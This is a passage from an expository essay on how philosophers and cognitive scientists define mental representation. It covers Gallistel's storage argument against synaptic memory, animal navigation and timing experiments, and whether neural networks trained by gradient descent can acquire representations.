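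Shea's conditions for representation are looser than Gallistel's, which matters for associative learning. After three pairings of tone and food, the Rescorla-Wagner learner of the previous section had a strength of 0.657. That strength varies with past reward, is added to the strengths of other cues, and helps the animal reach the feeder in time. On a generous reading of Shea's conditions, it might therefore count as a representation of how much food to expect. Gallistel doesn't count such a strength as a symbol, because nobody can work out any one feature of the training from it.

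The philosopher William Ramsey asks what a theory gains by calling a state a representation, which he calls the job description challenge. Ward (2026) explains that Ramsey separates the question of what makes a physical state function as a representation from the question of what it represents, and that the challenge concerns the first. A common answer is that a state represents whatever regularly and reliably causes it. Akagi's *Representation Re-construed* gives the examples Ramsey has in mind: edge-detecting cells in the visual cortex, fly-detecting cells in the frog, and the mechanism by which a Venus flytrap detects prey. Saying that touch makes the flytrap close seems to explain everything that saying the trap represents an insect would explain.

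In *The receptor notion and its problems* (2009), a chapter from the online edition of his 2007 book *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey grants that theories modelled on classical computation can meet the challenge. According to a review of the book, they can do so because treating the internal states of a model or simulation as representations explains how the system solves its problem. The ant's sum meets the challenge for the same reason, since it would be hard to explain why the ant turns to 207° after those three legs without mentioning that the two numbers stand for its position. Ramsey thought that connectionist networks mostly fail the challenge because their theorists tend to rely on the flytrap kind of representation.

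Ward proposes that a state that directs behaviour counts as a representation only if it can be separated from particular behaviours. The ant's position sum meets this condition too, since the ant uses it to set a course home and can also use it to record where food is for the next trip.

A set of conditions meant for artificial networks comes from Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. Harding cuts a network in two at a hidden layer. The upstream part turns an input into a list of activations, and the downstream part turns the activations into an output. The pattern of activations represents a property of the inputs if it meets three conditions:

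- **Information:** the activations bear information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property for some input.

Harding imagines that BERT, a language network, has been trained to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical and wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suggests that the network misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. For this explanation to be true, the network's activations must normally carry information about parts of speech, the later layers must use that information, and the activations for this sentence must represent "waltzes" as a verb.

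A representation, unlike information, can be false. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) describes information as whatever one can learn from an object's causal history, so it is always true. A rock warmed by the sun carries information about temperature but can't be wrong about it. The displaced ant can be wrong about its position, and this error explains where it searches. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the three conditions to a small network that computes whether two pairs of items are alike, meaning both matched or both unmatched. One internal variable tracks whether a pair matches, and the network uses it to compute its answer. When the variable takes the wrong value for a pair, it is natural to say that the network misrepresents the pair, which helps explain its wrong answer.

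*Representation in large language models* (2025) adopts conditions close to the first two, information and use, but drops the third, misrepresentation, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone. Unlike Harding, the paper doesn't tie representation to a particular task. That seems right for Gallistel's purposes, since the point of storing a fact is that the learner can later use it in tasks nobody anticipated.

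### "Representation" in machine learning

Machine learning researchers use the word "representation" much more loosely. As Harding notes, they often use it for any internal state of a network, as a synonym for hidden-layer activations. In this sense, a network with random weights has representations before it has learned anything. Its activations may carry a lot of information, because different inputs usually produce different activations, and someone who knew the weights could often work back to the input.

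But carrying information isn't enough to meet any of the philosophical criteria. Suppose a hidden unit's activation tracks the sun's bearing exactly, but every outgoing connection has a weight of zero. In the machine learning sense, the unit is part of the network's representation of its input. Yet changing its activation would never change the output, so the network doesn't use the unit, doesn't exploit its correspondence with the sun's bearing, and performs no better because of it. Calling the unit a representation of the sun's bearing therefore wouldn't help explain the network's behavior.

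A report that a network has learned "good representations" may thus mean only that its hidden activations make convenient inputs for another program. That can be a valuable engineering result, but it does not answer Gallistel and Matzel's question about what the network learned.

### The storage argument

Gallistel's criterion requires symbols that last, and an associative learner's only lasting record is the strengths of its connections. The 2008 essay argues that these strengths can't be symbols. Laid out in steps, with the conclusion at the end, the argument is:

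1. Conditioned behaviour depends on remembered quantities, such as the time between a tone and food.
2. The strength of a connection depends on many features of training at once, including that delay, the loudness of the tone, the tastiness of the food, the interval between pairings and the number of pairings.
3. Different combinations of these features can produce the same strength, so nothing can recover one of them from the strength alone.
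4. A brain can compute only with quantities that it can recover from memory.
5. A single connection strength therefore doesn't store the quantities on which conditioned behaviour depends.

The Rescorla-Wagner learner, for example, reached a strength of 0.51 after two trials, but a single trial at a learning rate of 0.51, which a louder tone might produce, could have led to the same strength. Trettenbrein (2016) adds in *The Demise of the Synapse As the Locus of Memory* that recovering useful information from such strengths would require a different decoding rule for every synapse.

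A stored value can still represent an aspect of experience when many different experiences lead to it. Millions of paths lead to the position sum (20, 40), so the ant can't recover its path from the sum, but it can recover its displacement, which is all it needs. Gallistel requires only that one be able to work back from a symbol to the aspect of experience it represents. The objection to connection strengths therefore has to be that they preserve no single aspect, and whether that is true depends on the learning rule. Under some schedules, as the previous section showed, a Rescorla-Wagner strength settles at the difference a tone makes to the probability of shock, which is a definite fact about the world, though not a duration.

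An associative theorist can also reject the opening premise that the animal remembers durations. Its learning might depend on the delay between tone and food without any record of that delay, just as a plant's growth depends on rainfall without any record of the rain. Gershman (2022), in *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity*, makes this distinction between sensitivity to time and a usable code for time. He agrees with Gallistel and Matzel because animals seem to reuse learned intervals in experiments on timing in conditioning.

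Gallistel also argues that even if a connection's strength did encode one quantity, the receiving cell could not read it. The signal's effect is the product of the connection's strength and the incoming firing rate, so an effect of 6 could come from a strength of 0.2 and a rate of 30 or from a strength of 0.6 and a rate of 10. This argument looks weaker than the one about mixing, because a neuron that always fired at a known rate would make the strength readable. Artificial networks commonly include an input fixed at 1 for other reasons.

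### Patterns over many connections

The storage argument is about the strength of a single connection, so it applies to memory as a whole only if each remembered quantity has to be stored in one connection. Defenders of the synaptic theory reject that assumption. In *The Synaptic Theory of Memory*, Langille and Brown (2018) reply to Trettenbrein that a memory consists of changes across widespread groups of neurons, which Hebb called cell assemblies. Montague and Sejnowski (1994) had already noted that theoretical work generally assumed synaptic changes account for learning by acting over large populations. They attributed the assumption's popularity partly to its intuitive appeal and partly to a lack of good alternatives.

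Two connections are enough to show why the number of connections matters. Suppose both learn from the same pairings, one at a rate of 0.3 and the other at 0.1. The experimenter varies the number of trials and the size of the meal, and the size of the meal sets the ceiling on associative strength.

| Training | Strength at rate 0.3 | Strength at rate 0.1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trial, ceiling 1.7 | 0.51 | 0.17 | 3.00 |
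| Two trials, ceiling 1 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 2.68 |
| Three trials, ceiling 0.776 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 2.42 |

The faster connection has the same strength in every row, but the ratio of the two strengths depends only on the number of trials. Someone who knows the ratio can calculate the number of trials, and then the ceiling from either strength. So a pair of strengths can preserve information that is lost in a single strength. Some downstream circuit would have to do this decoding, and it would need more connections if there were more unknown quantities.

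The set of connections that change can also store a duration, whatever their exact strengths. In the standard account of how animals learn to blink just before a puff of air to the eye, different neurons fire at different times after the warning tone. Learning alters the connections of the neurons that fire just before the puff, so the set of altered connections records the interval between the tone and the puff. The output can use this synaptic memory for time directly.

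Gershman is sceptical that such schemes solve the general problem. Patterns of neural activity can represent elapsed time or position for a while, but noise degrades them, and a long-term memory has to survive after the activity stops. Models that store routes in the connections of the hippocampus, a brain region important for navigation, overwrite one goal when the animal learns another. One fix lets the current goal adjust the map, but then the goal's location has to be stored elsewhere. But these objections apply to particular models, and they don't prove that no pattern of connections could solve the problem.

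### A duration inside one cell

In 2014, Johansson and colleagues tested the central claim of the account of blinking. They studied Purkinje cells, the output neurons of the cerebellar cortex, which normally fire continuously and cause a blink when they pause. In ferrets whose higher brain they had disconnected, they stimulated the incoming nerve fibres directly. As Gershman recounts, they stimulated one set of fibres every 10 milliseconds for 200 to 800 milliseconds, in place of the tone, and then the fibre that normally signals the puff of air.

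The same fibres fired at every pulse, so no fibre marked a particular moment. Weakening their connections would have had the same effect at every pulse, so it could not have recorded the interval. The Purkinje cells still learned to pause at the right time. Johansson and colleagues concluded that both the timing mechanism and the memory lie within the cell. In later work, single cells learned more than one interval.

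In this experiment a learned duration governs the cell's response, and the strengths of the connections don't seem to store it. This agrees with the storage argument's conclusion but doesn't test the reason for it, that a strength mixes many features of training so that they can't be recovered. The result also counts against the synaptic reply in the one case where that reply had a detailed mechanism. Langille and Brown point out that the memory may still be linked to particular synapses, and that a Purkinje cell can affect behaviour only through its connections with other cells. These points support a role for synapses in expressing the memory, but they do little to show that synapses store the interval. The finding covers only one type of cell and intervals below a second, so it may not extend to an animal that waits ten seconds for food.

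### Long-term potentiation and learned behaviour

A separate line of evidence is Gallistel and Matzel's finding that long-term potentiation matches the facts of conditioning poorly. Gershman's survey adds details on three of the mismatches:

| Property | Learned behaviour | Long-term potentiation |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between events | One trial can teach an animal to avoid a sweet drink when sickness follows 12 hours later | Impulses more than about 40–60 milliseconds apart produce no change |
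| Spacing of trials | Longer gaps between trials speed learning | Longer gaps weakened the effect in one study; in another, the benefit had vanished at 10 minutes |
| Persistence | Some memories last nearly a lifetime | Usually hours in tissue outside the body, longer in living animals |

Some of these mismatches might be resolved. A cell could keep a chemical trace of an event and strengthen the connection later, which would extend the window to seconds. For aversions with delays of up to three hours, there is evidence that learning depends on sustained chemical changes in a region of the cortex. Langille and Brown also distinguish an early form of potentiation, which lasts an hour or two, from a late form, which requires new proteins and, they say, lasts about as long as long-term memory. Their account differs from Gershman's partly because estimates of persistence depend on whether one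 counts measurements in tissue or in living animals.

The strongest evidence that synapses store memories comes from interventions. In 2014, Nabavi and colleagues used light to strengthen and weaken connections in the amygdala, a region involved in fear, and created a fear memory, switched it off and switched it on again. Gershman objects that this doesn't separate storing a memory from expressing it. If a cell stored the memory internally but needed its synapses to express it, weakening the synapses would also abolish the fear.

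Ryan and colleagues gave rodents a drug that blocks protein production, which prevented lasting strengthening of synapses and left the animals unable to show a learned fear. When the researchers used light to activate the cells that had been active during learning, the fear returned. Trettenbrein takes this to show that strengthening synapses isn't critical to forming a memory. A more cautious reading is that the memory didn't depend on the strengthening the drug blocked, but may have depended on other changes in the network.

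Synapses are also replaced over time. In a mouse's auditory cortex, most of the small protrusions that carry synapses disappear within three weeks and new ones replace them. Langille and Brown answer that a memory spread over many synapses can survive losing some at a time, and that a self-renewing enzyme, PKMζ, can maintain the strengths of those that remain. Gershman accepts that models can cope with ordinary turnover but finds more drastic remodelling harder to explain, as in fruit flies, which retain an odour aversion from the larval stage into adulthood although metamorphosis takes apart connections that larvae need to learn it.

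### Proposals that combine the two

Gallistel suspects that the symbols are molecules inside neurons, perhaps made of the same material as genes. Some recent experiments make this more plausible. Injecting RNA from trained sea slugs into untrained ones transferred a heightened reflex, and nematode worms that ate extracts of trained worms avoided a harmful bacterium that untrained worms find attractive. But transferring a reflex or an aversion does not show that a number, such as ten seconds, can be transferred, and earlier claims of memory transfer between rodents held up in only about half of the studies.

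In Gershman's own proposal, molecules inside the cell store a generative model, which describes how hidden causes in the world produce what the animal senses. Synapses store an inference model, a fast mapping from sensations back to their probable causes. If a generative model contained the fact that food follows a tone by ten seconds, the inference model would help the animal judge, from a noisy sound, whether the tone had occurred. Gershman accepts the storage argument for facts like the ten-second interval. But he rejects Gallistel's further claim that changes at synapses play no part in memory, which would mean that these changes use a lot of resources and serve no function.

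In this proposal, one brain learns both a mapping and a representation, and training improves them together. The speculative part is the claim that the two are stored in different materials. As Gershman notes, earlier models of the same kind kept both sets of parameters in synapses, so the mathematics doesn't require the facts to be stored in molecules.

Fitch (2023), in *Cellular computation and cognition*, also accepts that synapses can't be the only place information is stored, but sees no need for a code in RNA or DNA. No known mechanism could translate a pattern of synaptic strengths into a sequence of bases. Fitch suggests that neurons instead store information in the shape and connections of their branches and in chemical marks that control which genes are active. Fitch therefore rejects Gallistel's guess about what replaces single synaptic strengths, but none of the premises about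 those strengths.

Unlike most of the biological objections, the mixing of variables also applies to artificial networks. Each weight is the sum of thousands of small corrections from different examples, so nobody could read a fact off it. Gallistel concludes from this that a neural network lacks a symbolic memory and therefore can't compute measures of similarity or the relative probabilities of two possible matches. The claim about computation is too strong for current networks, which routinely assign a probability to every possible answer. The claim about memory is harder to judge, partly because a language model can also use the text in its context window, which might count as a memory that it reads and writes. The example of the two connections also shows that a group of weights can preserve quantities that no single weight does.

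## Animal behaviour that was never trained

Behavioural experiments can test the two accounts even though the physical basis of memory is still unknown. An experimenter leaves something out of an animal's training, such as the reward or the direct route home, and later sets a task that depends on it. If the animal succeeds, an associative theorist has to add something to the theory to explain the success, and that addition may itself be a representation, even if the theorist calls it something else.

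### Rats that found no food

In 1929, Hugh Blodgett ran hungry rats once a day through a maze with six choice points. Some found food at the end from the first day, and others found none until the seventh. Until then, the second group kept entering blind alleys and seemed to learn very little. The day after their first meal in the maze, their errors fell steeply, almost to the level of the rats fed there from the start. Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik confirmed the result in 1930, using a maze with fourteen choice points and withholding food from one group until the eleventh day. On the twelfth, that group made about as few errors as rats that had found food every day. Psychologists call this latent learning because it doesn't show in behaviour until the animal has a use for it.

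After one meal in the maze, the regularly fed rats still made many errors, whereas the late-fed rats made few. Both groups had been rewarded equally often, so the late-fed rats must have learned something during their ten days of wandering. That would be impossible if only reward could connect a choice point to the correct turn.

One associative reply is that the wandering did bring small rewards. The experimenter lifted each rat out at the end of the maze, for instance, and even rats that never found food there improved slightly. Clark Hull, whose theory had made reward essential to learning, later proposed that reward also multiplies the strength of existing habits. Suppose ten days of wandering leave a rat with a strength of 0.3 for the correct turn and 0.2 for the wrong one. The gap of 0.1 would hardly show against the ordinary variability of behaviour. If food multiplies both strengths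 by five, they become 1.5 and 1.0, and the gap of 0.5 might keep the rat out of the blind alley without any representation of the maze.

Another reply uses stimulus-to-stimulus links. Each choice point becomes linked, through the turn the rat takes there, to the next place, and after one meal the last place becomes linked to food. In the simplest form of temporal-difference learning, however, the first meal strengthens only the last choice, the second also strengthens the choice before it, and so on, so the first of fourteen choices would gain nothing before the fourteenth meal. Since the rats needed only one meal, they would have to follow the links forward, from the turn in front of them to the food, before moving.

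Links that work this way count as a representation on a fairly loose criterion such as Shea's, because they correspond to the layout of the maze and the rat uses that correspondence to choose its turns. But they contain no distances or directions. In 1948 Tolman proposed something richer, a cognitive map, which is an internal map-like representation of the rat's surroundings that it uses to navigate. Dhein (2023) places this idea in the context of American behaviourism. Latent learning doesn't show whether rats use Tolman's map, a chain of links or Hull's multiplied habits, but it counts heavily against the theory that animals learn only what reward reinforces.

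### The sun before noon

The bees that Dyer and Dickinson let out only late in the day danced in the morning as though the sun were in the east. Gallistel adds that they placed it due east for the whole morning and then, around noon, switched abruptly to due west. In summer at that latitude, the sun rises north of east and moves clockwise along the horizon, reaching due south at noon. When it stood at 135°, halfway between east and south, the bees would have been 45° off. Bees that have seen the sun at several times of day adjust to its local course.

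In Gallistel's explanation, a bee inherits a function that relates the time on its internal clock to the sun's position, and experience sets the function's parameters, much as a few measurements fix the slope and height of a line. With too little experience, the function keeps its default shape, which is about right near the equator. From their afternoon flights, these bees learned which part of the local skyline the sun stands over late in the day. The inherited function placed the morning sun on the opposite side.

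An associative theorist can accept most of this but call the function an innate template, and say that the bees learned only a link between late afternoon and a stretch of skyline. This limits what the experiment proves, since the bees didn't learn where the morning sun is. But the template explains the dances only because it roughly matches the sun's course and the bee can combine it with the direction of the food. Where the template differs from the sun's actual course, the bee makes a corresponding error. The template is therefore a representation, although a mostly inherited one that learning adjusts.

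An older finding by Karl von Frisch, also in Gallistel's review, is that bees kept in a closed hive for hours after watching a dance allowed for the sun's movement when they flew out. Suppose the food is due south and the sun is at 120°, so the dance indicates a direction 60° to the right of the sun. By the time the hive opens, the sun has moved to 180°. A bee that repeated the danced angle would fly off at 240°, while one that allowed for the sun's movement would fly south, directly toward the sun. The bees may have made this correction when they left or, as Gallistel points out, they may have converted the dance into a compass bearing while they watched it. Either way, they flew at an angle to the sun that the dance had not indicated.

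### Bees carried off their route

To study what bees know about places, researchers catch a bee as it leaves a feeder, carry it elsewhere in a dark box and track its flight by radar. *The Waggle Dance as an Intended Flight* describes the usual result. The bee first flies the course that would have taken it home from the feeder. It then searches for a while before flying straight for several hundred metres, either to the hive or to the feeder and then the hive, although it could see neither when it set out.

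A cognitive map would explain that last flight. According to *Unpacking the navigation toolbox*, a map must at least place several locations in one coordinate system, so that the animal can compute a path between any two of them. *No Need for a Cognitive Map* (Cruse and Wehner, 2011) proposed instead that insects combine dead reckoning with independent landmark memories. In such a scheme, the bee stores a home vector, such as "fly northeast for 100 metres", with each landmark. A displaced bee recognises the landmarks around it and flies the average of their vectors.

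Cheeseman, Millar and colleagues (2014), in *Way-finding in displaced clock-shifted bees proves bees use a cognitive map*, tested this scheme by setting the bees' clocks wrong. Bees take compass directions from the sun and correct them for the time of day, so a wrong clock should rotate every stored home vector. Six hours of anaesthesia delayed the clock. At a release site without prominent landmarks, untreated bees set off on average at 322° and treated bees at 24°, a difference of 62°. A bee that made the same error with a home vector of 500 m would end up about 515 m from the hive. Yet once the bees had discovered that they were in the wrong place, the two groups did about equally well:

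| | Treated bees | Untreated bees |
|---|---|---|
| Returned to the hive | 19 of 24 | 11 of 13 |
| Mean flight time after the first leg | 154 s | 140 s |
| Mean distance after the first leg | 1,687 m | 1,452 m |

In a second experiment, the bees could see a row of bushes they knew from training, and the treatment had no clear effect even on the first leg of their flight.

The argument relies on finding no difference, and small groups can easily hide a real one. Cheeseman and colleagues therefore calculated how much better one hypothesis predicted the results than another. The hypothesis of no effect predicted the proportion of bees that got home 3.54 times better than one that allowed an effect of any size up to a devastating one. It did only 1.05 times better than a hypothesis that the treatment lowered the proportion by at most 20%, so the data barely favour either of those two. The bees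 probably didn't become hopelessly lost, but a moderate impairment remains possible.

Thirteen specialists, including Fred Dyer of the incubator experiment, rejected the claim of proof in *Still no convincing evidence for cognitive map use by honeybees* (Cheung, Collett and colleagues, 2014). They object that Cheeseman and colleagues assume a bee can use the landscape to work out where it is but not to guide itself directly. Insects can also navigate by view matching, in which they remember the panorama they saw when facing the right way and later turn until the current view matches it as closely as possible. Cheung and colleagues reconstructed the skyline at the site and compared the view from the feeder towards the hive with the views from two release points. At both points, the match was best when the view faced roughly towards the hive.

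Cheeseman and colleagues chose an area where nothing on the skyline rose more than 2° above the horizon, which they took to be the limit of a bee's vision. Each picture element in the reconstruction covers 4°, but a low line of trees still darkens the elements it partly fills. Whether a flying bee can use such faint differences depends on its eyes, which the reconstruction doesn't test. The letter also suggests that the anaesthetic may have erased the home vector without shifting anything. The direction expected from the clock shift was also the direction of the feeder, and at least 8 of the 24 treated bees in the first experiment flew there first. Dyer told Scientific American that he was not yet convinced of a map, but that the experiment was good evidence against bees adding up sun-based vectors. The letter he signed questions that evidence too.

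View matching is the most successful associative explanation of any of these experiments. A familiar view evokes the heading that went with it, and a similar view evokes a similar heading, which is almost exactly recapitulation. Researchers can also measure similarity, as the difference between two images, before seeing where the bee goes. The bee needs to store views, but not the spatial relations between places.

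View matching has more trouble with an experiment that Randolf Menzel's group published in 2011, which Gallistel describes. The bees knew one feeding place from their own flights and a second only from watching other bees dance. When they found the first empty, they searched around it and then flew directly to the second, provided the angle between the two places, as seen from the hive, was small enough. Suppose the first place is 400 m north of the hive, and the second is 300 m east and 400 m north. The shortcut is the difference between the two positions:

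(300, 400) − (0, 400) = (300, 0)

The bee should fly 300 m east. A dance gives a distance and a direction but no view, so view matching could explain this flight only if the bee had already visited the place the dance indicates and could somehow connect its memory of that place with the dance.

A bee doesn't need a full map to subtract vectors, since it could store several vectors without placing the whole landscape in one frame of reference. Patel, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee*, found that walking bumblebees keep several vectors in long-term memory at once and recall them at a familiar place. But stored vectors that the bee can subtract still count as a representation by Gallistel's criterion, for the same reason that the desert ant's running total does. Much of the dispute over maps is therefore about how much a bee represents, and only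 the defenders of view matching deny that it needs to represent the relative positions of places at all.

### Jays and rotting worms

Some jays bury food and dig it up later. *Time and Associative Learning* (Balsam, Drew and Gallistel, 2010) describes a 2001 experiment in which Clayton, Yu and Dickinson had jays bury peanuts, worms and crickets. When the jays returned after 4 hours, they went for the worms, their favourite. Once they had learned that buried worms had rotted by 28 hours and crickets by 100, they looked for the crickets first after 28 hours and went for the peanuts after 100.

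To choose like this, a bird has to remember what it buried, where, and how long ago. It also seems to remember who was watching. According to Gallistel, a jay that has stolen from other jays is likely to come back alone and move food it buried in front of a dominant bird. He argues that the bird works out the time since burial from a remembered date and the present one, then compares this with how long that kind of food takes to rot.

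The associative reply is that the jays had experienced these very delays and could have learned from them without subtracting dates. If the memory of burying a worm fades, its faintness can serve as a stimulus, and the bird can learn that a memory this faint goes with a foul worm. Intermediate delays would produce intermediate faintness, so the bird could generalise to them by similarity. This could explain how the bird takes account of elapsed time, but the same degree of faintness has to turn it away from one spot and towards another, so it still needs a separate record of what lies at each place.

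In 2003, the same three researchers ran a better test. After jays had buried their food but before they recovered it, the researchers gave them new information about how fast crickets decay, and the birds reversed their preferences. The faintness of the memory alone can't explain that, since a memory of that age had previously gone with good crickets. An associative theorist might answer that one bad cricket makes all crickets less attractive, as happens with any food that has become repellent. That seems a reasonable explanation of the change in appetite, but it again relies on the bird knowing which hiding places contain crickets.

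### Relative time and the speed of learning

Timing experiments mostly use ordinary conditioned responses, and their relevance to the two accounts lies in how fast those responses appear. In a 1977 pigeon experiment reviewed by Balsam and colleagues, food arrived 4 to 32 seconds after a key lit up. When the gap between trials stayed at 48 seconds, the birds needed more pairings of light and food at longer delays before they began to respond. When the gap grew in proportion to the delay, the number of pairings needed stayed about the same.

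The quantity that matters is informativeness, Gallistel's term for the average wait between rewards divided by the wait once the signal comes on. With a 4-second signal and a 48-second gap between signals, food arrives every 52 seconds on average, so the informativeness is 52/4 = 13.

| Signal | Gap between trials | Average wait between rewards | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 48 s | 52 s | 13 |
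| 8 s | 96 s | 104 s | 13 |
| 32 s | 384 s | 416 s | 13 |
| 32 s | 48 s | 80 s | 2.5 |

In his 2025 article in *Perspectives on Behavior Science*, Gallistel gives a law for the number of rewards, N, that an animal needs before it responds:

N = k / (ratio − 1)

Here k is a constant for the species and procedure. Thirsty mice with a ratio of 60 needed a median of 92 rewards, so k is 92 × 59 = 5,428. For a ratio of 600, the law then predicts 5,428/599, or about 9 rewards, and the mice in that group needed 8.5. For ordinary conditioning in pigeons and rats, k is about twenty times smaller. A value of 260 would give about 22 rewards for the first three rows of the table and 173 for the last. Because k has to be estimated from data, the law predicts one group's speed from another's. It also implies that, at high ratios, crowding trials together saves almost no time. If one group learns in 48 trials,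 a group whose trials are eight times further apart should learn in about six, which takes the same total time. The pattern extends to signals that no food is coming. *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* reports similar learning rates for 20-second and 80-second tones of this kind when the ratio was the same.

The Rescorla-Wagner rule updates strengths trial by trial, so it doesn't cover gaps in which nothing happens. To include them, Rescorla and Wagner divided the gaps into imaginary two-minute trials on which the room went unreinforced. Gallistel objects that the length is arbitrary. Shocks that arrive at random at a rate of 0.25 a minute average 0.5 per two-minute slice but only about 0.004 per one-second slice, so the strengths approach zero as the slices shrink. A defender could divide each strength by the length of the slice, which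 restores a steady 0.25 a minute. The strength would then be an estimate of a rate, which is what Gallistel says the animal computes.

In 1981, Gibbon and Balsam tried to save the associative account by making the response depend on the signal's strength relative to the background's, with the intervals between events setting the maximum for each. Balsam and his co-authors later accepted that the animal must then learn the intervals very quickly to set these maximums, which leaves the slow associative process that follows without a clear purpose. Here, the addition to the associative account is explicitly a representation of time.

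An animal may learn less about a long signal without measuring anything, because habituation makes its attention wane before the food arrives. Austen, Pickering and colleagues (2021), in *Dissociating Representations of Time and Number in Reinforcement-Rate Learning*, tested this in mice that lacked GluA1, part of a receptor that short-term habituation depends on. When food followed every signal, normal mice responded more to a 10-second signal than to a 40-second one, while mice without GluA1 responded about equally to both, as the habituation account predicts.

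Further experiments separated the rate of reward from the number of rewards. If food follows a 10-second signal a quarter of the time and a 40-second signal every time, both signals yield an average of one pellet per 40 seconds of signal, but over the same number of trials the longer one is paired with food four times as often. Overall, normal mice responded according to the rate and altered mice according to the number of pairings. Austen and colleagues conclude that mice encode number and time explicitly and need GluA1 to combine them. But the altered mice behaved much as a simple associative learner would, so it might equally be that mice have both kinds of learning and the mutation removes one. Response rates also don't reflect reward rate alone, since *Delay of Reinforcement Versus Rate of Reinforcement in Pavlovian Conditioning* found weaker responding to signals with food after 40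 seconds than to those with food after 10.

### One press, sixteen minutes

If only relative time matters, an animal should be able to learn from a single event after a very long delay, provided the event is rare enough. Gallistel and Shahan tested this in 2024. As Gallistel recounts, they first left rats for a long time in a chamber without food, so the animals expected little food and were not very active. Then a lever appeared, and one press brought food 2 minutes later in the first experiment and 16 minutes later in the second. Presses during the wait had no effect. Each rat had a partner that received food at the same moments whatever it did. After the first rewarded press, the rat whose press had produced the food pressed more than its partner in most pairs.

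Associative theories usually bridge a delay with a trace, which an action leaves behind and which fades until reward arrives. If a trace halves every minute, 1/65,536 of it remains after 16 minutes. A slower trace would survive, but the rat sniffs and grooms in the meantime, and those more recent acts would have stronger traces than the press. The ratio is higher for the press because pressing is rare. If the rat's presses come on average three hours apart and food follows one after 16 minutes, the ratio is 180/16, or about 11, which is within the range of 6 to 32 that Gallistel reports. If the rat grooms every few minutes anyway, grooming a minute before the food is weak evidence that grooming produced it. A trace theory could match this by weighting each trace by how rare the action is, but the animal would then need a record of how often it does things.

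Gallistel's restatement of associative learning makes such records central. He holds that the brain keeps a time-stamped record of events, computes rates from it, and assigns each reward to whatever best accounts for it. He illustrates the last step with Rescorla's rats, which spent a tenth of their time hearing a tone. Let r be the rate of shock due to the room and t the rate due to the tone. For rats shocked only during the tone, at 0.25 a minute, the overall rate was 0.025, so:

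r + 0.1t = 0.025
r + t = 0.25

The solution is t = 0.25 and r = 0, which attributes all the shocks to the tone. For rats shocked at 0.25 a minute throughout, both right-hand sides are 0.25, so the solution attributes all the shocks to the room. This matches Rescorla's results and explains why the second group came to fear the room. The calculation needs no free parameters or imaginary trials, but it does need the time-stamped record, whose existence Gallistel infers from behaviour. Gershman showed that a rule close to the associative one can also arrive at the rates.

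Rabbits provide more direct evidence that animals store the durations themselves. In a 2001 study described by Balsam and colleagues, Ohyama and Mauk paired a tone with a mild shock near the eye 700 milliseconds later, but stopped before the rabbits had begun to blink at the tone. They then trained the same rabbits with a delay of 200 milliseconds until they blinked reliably. When the tone later sounded for 1,250 milliseconds, the rabbits blinked at 200 milliseconds and again at 700, although they had never made the second blink in training. An associative theorist can still apply the standard synaptic account of blinking, by supposing that the early training changed the connections too little to cause a blink until the later training made blinking easier. On that explanation, the connections stored the 700-millisecond delay before it had any effect on the rabbits' behaviour.

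## Whether training on input-output pairs can produce a representation

A bee that places the morning sun in the east starts life with an inherited function. An artificial network starts with random weights, and its training consists of inputs paired with correct outputs. Gallistel and Matzel's description of associative learning therefore suggests an argument that such a network can't acquire a representation at all:

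1. Gradient descent changes a network only through its errors on the training examples.
2. What a learner acquires in this way is a mapping from inputs to outputs.
3. A learned mapping repeats its training, giving trained outputs, or similar ones, to trained inputs, or similar ones.
4. Networks trained by gradient descent therefore do not learn representations.

### The premises

The claim about errors is nearly true. Gradient descent depends on the data only through the loss, so a fact that doesn't change the loss can't affect the weights. But many training programs also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, whether or not the network made an error. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay setting of 1, each step multiplies a weight by 0.999. A weight of 1 that no longer affected any answer would fall to about 0.37 after a thousand steps. Decay therefore favours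 networks that give the same answers with smaller weights.

To claim that the learner acquires a mapping is to confuse the function that training fits with the mechanism that computes it. On bearings from 240° to 300°, the table and the subtracting device described earlier give identical dances, so their losses are identical and can't determine which one a network comes to resemble. That depends on the network's inductive bias, which comes from its architecture, its starting weights and pressures such as weight decay. Training on input-output pairs therefore leaves open whether a network will end up with anything better than a table.

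Natural selection, like gradient descent, acts only on results. Colonies whose bees found food and came home left more descendants, whatever went on inside the bees' brains. Gallistel nevertheless holds that this process gave bees an inherited function for the sun's course. If natural selection can build a representation over many generations, then responding only to results doesn't in itself prevent gradient descent from building one.

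As with animals, the claim about repetition depends on how similarity is measured. Hidden layers can produce nearly the same activations for two inputs that have nothing in common in the input code, or very different activations for inputs that differ in one digit. If "similar" refers to the input code, a trained network may well give the right answer for an input even when all similar training inputs had different answers. If it refers to the network's own hidden activations, there are almost no such cases, since inputs with the same activations must get the same output. As with the desert ant's paths, a measure of similarity that the learner supplies may already include the representation in question.

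### Critics and defenders

In 2017, Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman contrasted pattern recognition with model building. As *An update on Empiricism vs Rationalism debates* recounts, they argued that a machine that learns as people do would build causal models of the world, start from intuitive theories of physics and psychology, and combine familiar parts in new ways. They said that people learn more than networks from far fewer examples because people never start from scratch.

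Lake and his co-authors left open whether a network trained only to predict could acquire concepts such as agent and goal. They thought that with enough examples it might approximate an infant's reasoning about other people without learning anything about goals, and that its predictions might then fail when the setting changed. Norbert Hornstein, the linguist who wrote the blog post, considers this far too cautious. He argues that agents, causes and forces are not observable, so no amount of matching patterns among observable things will produce concepts of them. His claim is stronger than theirs and easier to test, because one can train a network on data that leave out some state of the world and then look for a representation of that state inside the network.

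Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, accepts much of the critics' description of training but not their conclusion. He argues that most of modern AI learns in one way, by correcting errors through gradient descent. Language models predict a missing token, image generators predict the noise added to a picture, and game-playing systems predict how well a position will turn out. Associationists had long hoped for a single gradual, error-driven process that worked across domains.

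But Rothschild distinguishes the slow adjustment of weights during training from the fast processing that the trained network carries out. "What associationist training produces, however, is not itself associationist," he writes. He also gives associationism only limited credit. A convolutional network, for example, can learn to recognise objects because its design forces it to process every small patch of an image in the same way, and no classical associationist proposed anything like that.

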